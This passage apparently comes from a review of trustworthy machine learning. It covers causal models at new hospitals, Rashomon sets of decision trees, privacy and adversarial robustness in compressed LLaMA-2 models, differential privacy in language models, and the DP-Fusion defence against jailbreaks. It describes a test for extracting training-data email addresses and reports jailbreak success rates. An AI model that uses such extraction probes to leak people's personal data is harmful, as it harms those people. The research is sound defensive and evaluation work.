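The simulation's settings show how a model can fail at a new hospital. At the first hospital, the measurement error averages 0 and policies add 0.2 to the risk score. At the second, the error averages 1.5 and policies add 0.8. A model trained on those two hospitals could learn that each unit of error adds 0.4 to the score. At the third hospital, the error averages 3, so the model would predict that policies add 1.4, but they subtract 0.3.

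These results don't carry over easily to real data, because the researchers simulated the data and gave the causal model its true graph. Analysts would normally have to estimate the graph, and it's unclear how they could draw one for X-rays, since a single pixel has no fixed meaning.

Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that some of the causal model's advantage also comes from how they set up the test. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from legitimate variables, so any model that uses only those variables gets a perfect score. The fairness and privacy scores both depend on insurance, so leaving it out improves both.

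The privacy test measures whether an attacker can infer a patient's insurance type but does not cover membership inference. The noisy method is also less private than its stated ε of 1, because the team rescaled each variable to a standard deviation of 1, which puts the two insurance types at least 2 units apart. With the Laplace noise they used, ε is at least 2 for insurance alone.

The study tests robustness at a new hospital but not against an attacker. A causal model could be easy to attack, since someone who can alter the laboratory result can change the model's main input. The study does not measure uncertainty separately, but the Brier score it uses to measure robustness partly reflects calibration.

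### Sets of equally good models

Training many models often produces several that are about equally accurate. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best, such as 1 to 3 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues studied how using or publishing several models from this set affects robustness and privacy. They worked mainly with small decision trees on datasets such as COMPAS, which contains records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

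The researchers altered records to fool the most accurate tree, then tested the other trees on the same records. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to be more accurate under this attack. With two labels, if an attack makes the best tree wrong on every record, another tree is right exactly when it disagrees with the best tree, so a tree that disagrees on 30% of the altered records gets 30% right. An organisation that detects an attack could switch to a different tree without retraining. Switching also helped against attacks on several trees at once, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will withstand an attack.

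Researchers trained trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. Publishing more trees let the attacker reconstruct the training data more accurately, and sets of very different trees leaked more than sets of similar ones. Small neural networks showed the same trade-off between robustness and privacy.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish this leakage from membership privacy. They prove that when K of n records change, every model in the set stays in it if the allowed margin grows by 2K/n. For one patient among 50,000, that is an increase of 0.004 percentage points. They compare this stability to the intuition behind differential privacy, but it isn't a differential privacy guarantee. For example, if one tree qualifies only when a particular patient's record is in the data, publishing the exact set reveals that her record was included.

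### Compressed language models

Large language models take up a lot of memory, so developers often compress them. Low-rank compression replaces a large matrix of weights with the product of two thin ones. For example, replacing a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix with a 5,000 × 500 matrix and a 500 × 5,000 matrix reduces the number of entries from 25 million to 5 million.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, measured how compressing a language model with low-rank factorization affects privacy, adversarial robustness, ethics and fairness. One privacy test used the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages that often appears in training data. They gave the model the 200 tokens (words or parts of words) before an email address and checked whether it could complete the address. The score averages three accuracy rates, for the whole address, the username and the domain. Another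 test gave the model personal details in a conversation and then asked for them.

The table shows results for LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters and two versions of it compressed by the same method. The percentages in the column headings are the share of each matrix's total strength (the sum of its singular values) that the compression kept.

| Test | Original | 70% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
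| Enron leakage | 1.91% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| Revealed details from the conversation | 5.7% | 47.3% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy lost under attack: film reviews | 18.8 points | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Accuracy lost under attack: duplicate questions | 37.5 points | 16.4 | 9.9 |
| Accuracy lost under attack: sentence pairs | 6.8 points | 2.3 | −3.2 |

Compression reduced one kind of leakage and greatly increased the other. Asante and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can store less of its training text, but that compression also damages its ability to refuse requests. Their compression table lists an Enron leakage of 3.99% for the original model, but another table lists that figure for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The compressed models all leaked less than 1%, so Enron leakage fell whichever figure is right.

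The robustness results are harder to interpret because the paper reports only the loss of accuracy, not the accuracy on unaltered text. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no task would lose no accuracy when the text is altered. Compression may therefore have made the models seem more robust by making them worse at the task. The more heavily compressed version in the table also did much worse on moral questions with two possible answers, where its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 12.8% when it was given no examples first.

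Neither measure provides a guarantee, unlike differential privacy or a robustness certificate. The 0.02% leakage on Enron covers one way of extracting one kind of data. The robustness tests use a fixed set of altered texts, so a new attack aimed at the compressed model might succeed more often.

A model can also score well on the Enron test by refusing to answer. The chat version of the same LLaMA-2 model leaked only 0.02%, but it refused to give an address in 58% of cases. Refusing doesn't remove an address from the weights, so another prompt might still extract it. The chat model was also less robust on film reviews, where it lost 41.6 points under attack.

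### Language models with differential privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD, adversarial training or a fairness penalty, one at a time. They then trained a larger model on the smaller one's answers to see whether it would inherit the property. Robustness carried over, especially when they also trained the larger model adversarially, but privacy didn't. One likely reason is that the larger model learned from new texts, which the smaller model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

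Ramesh and colleagues tested VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pre-trained with differential privacy at ε = 2. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of similar size. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it came out in 2019, before the Wikipedia articles used to check the claims were written.

Calibration can conflict with truthfulness too. Ramesh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which implies that the fraction of a calibrated model's statements that are false is roughly equal to or greater than the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the facts appear once, about 20% or more of its statements will be false. A model can make fewer false statements by being overconfident about facts it has seen.

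Privacy noise also disturbs calibration and can shift probability towards false statements. The team simulated this with a simple word-prediction model and 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 of them true. Adding more noise steadily increased the share of false statements, while deliberately making the model overconfident in some training facts reduced it slightly. The team's full-size private models spread probability more widely, but this doesn't show whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

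*DP-Fusion* (2025) applies the mathematics of differential privacy when a model writes its answer, and tests this against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. The method computes two sets of next-word probabilities, one influenced by the suspicious text and one safe. It then mixes them, giving the first as much weight as possible while keeping the result within a chosen distance of the safe set. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, jailbreaks succeeded 51.2% of the time without this defence and never succeeded at strict settings. At such settings the suspicious text can barely affect the answer, so harmless text treated the same way would also have little effect. Like PixelDP, the method gives no privacy guarantee to the people in the training data.
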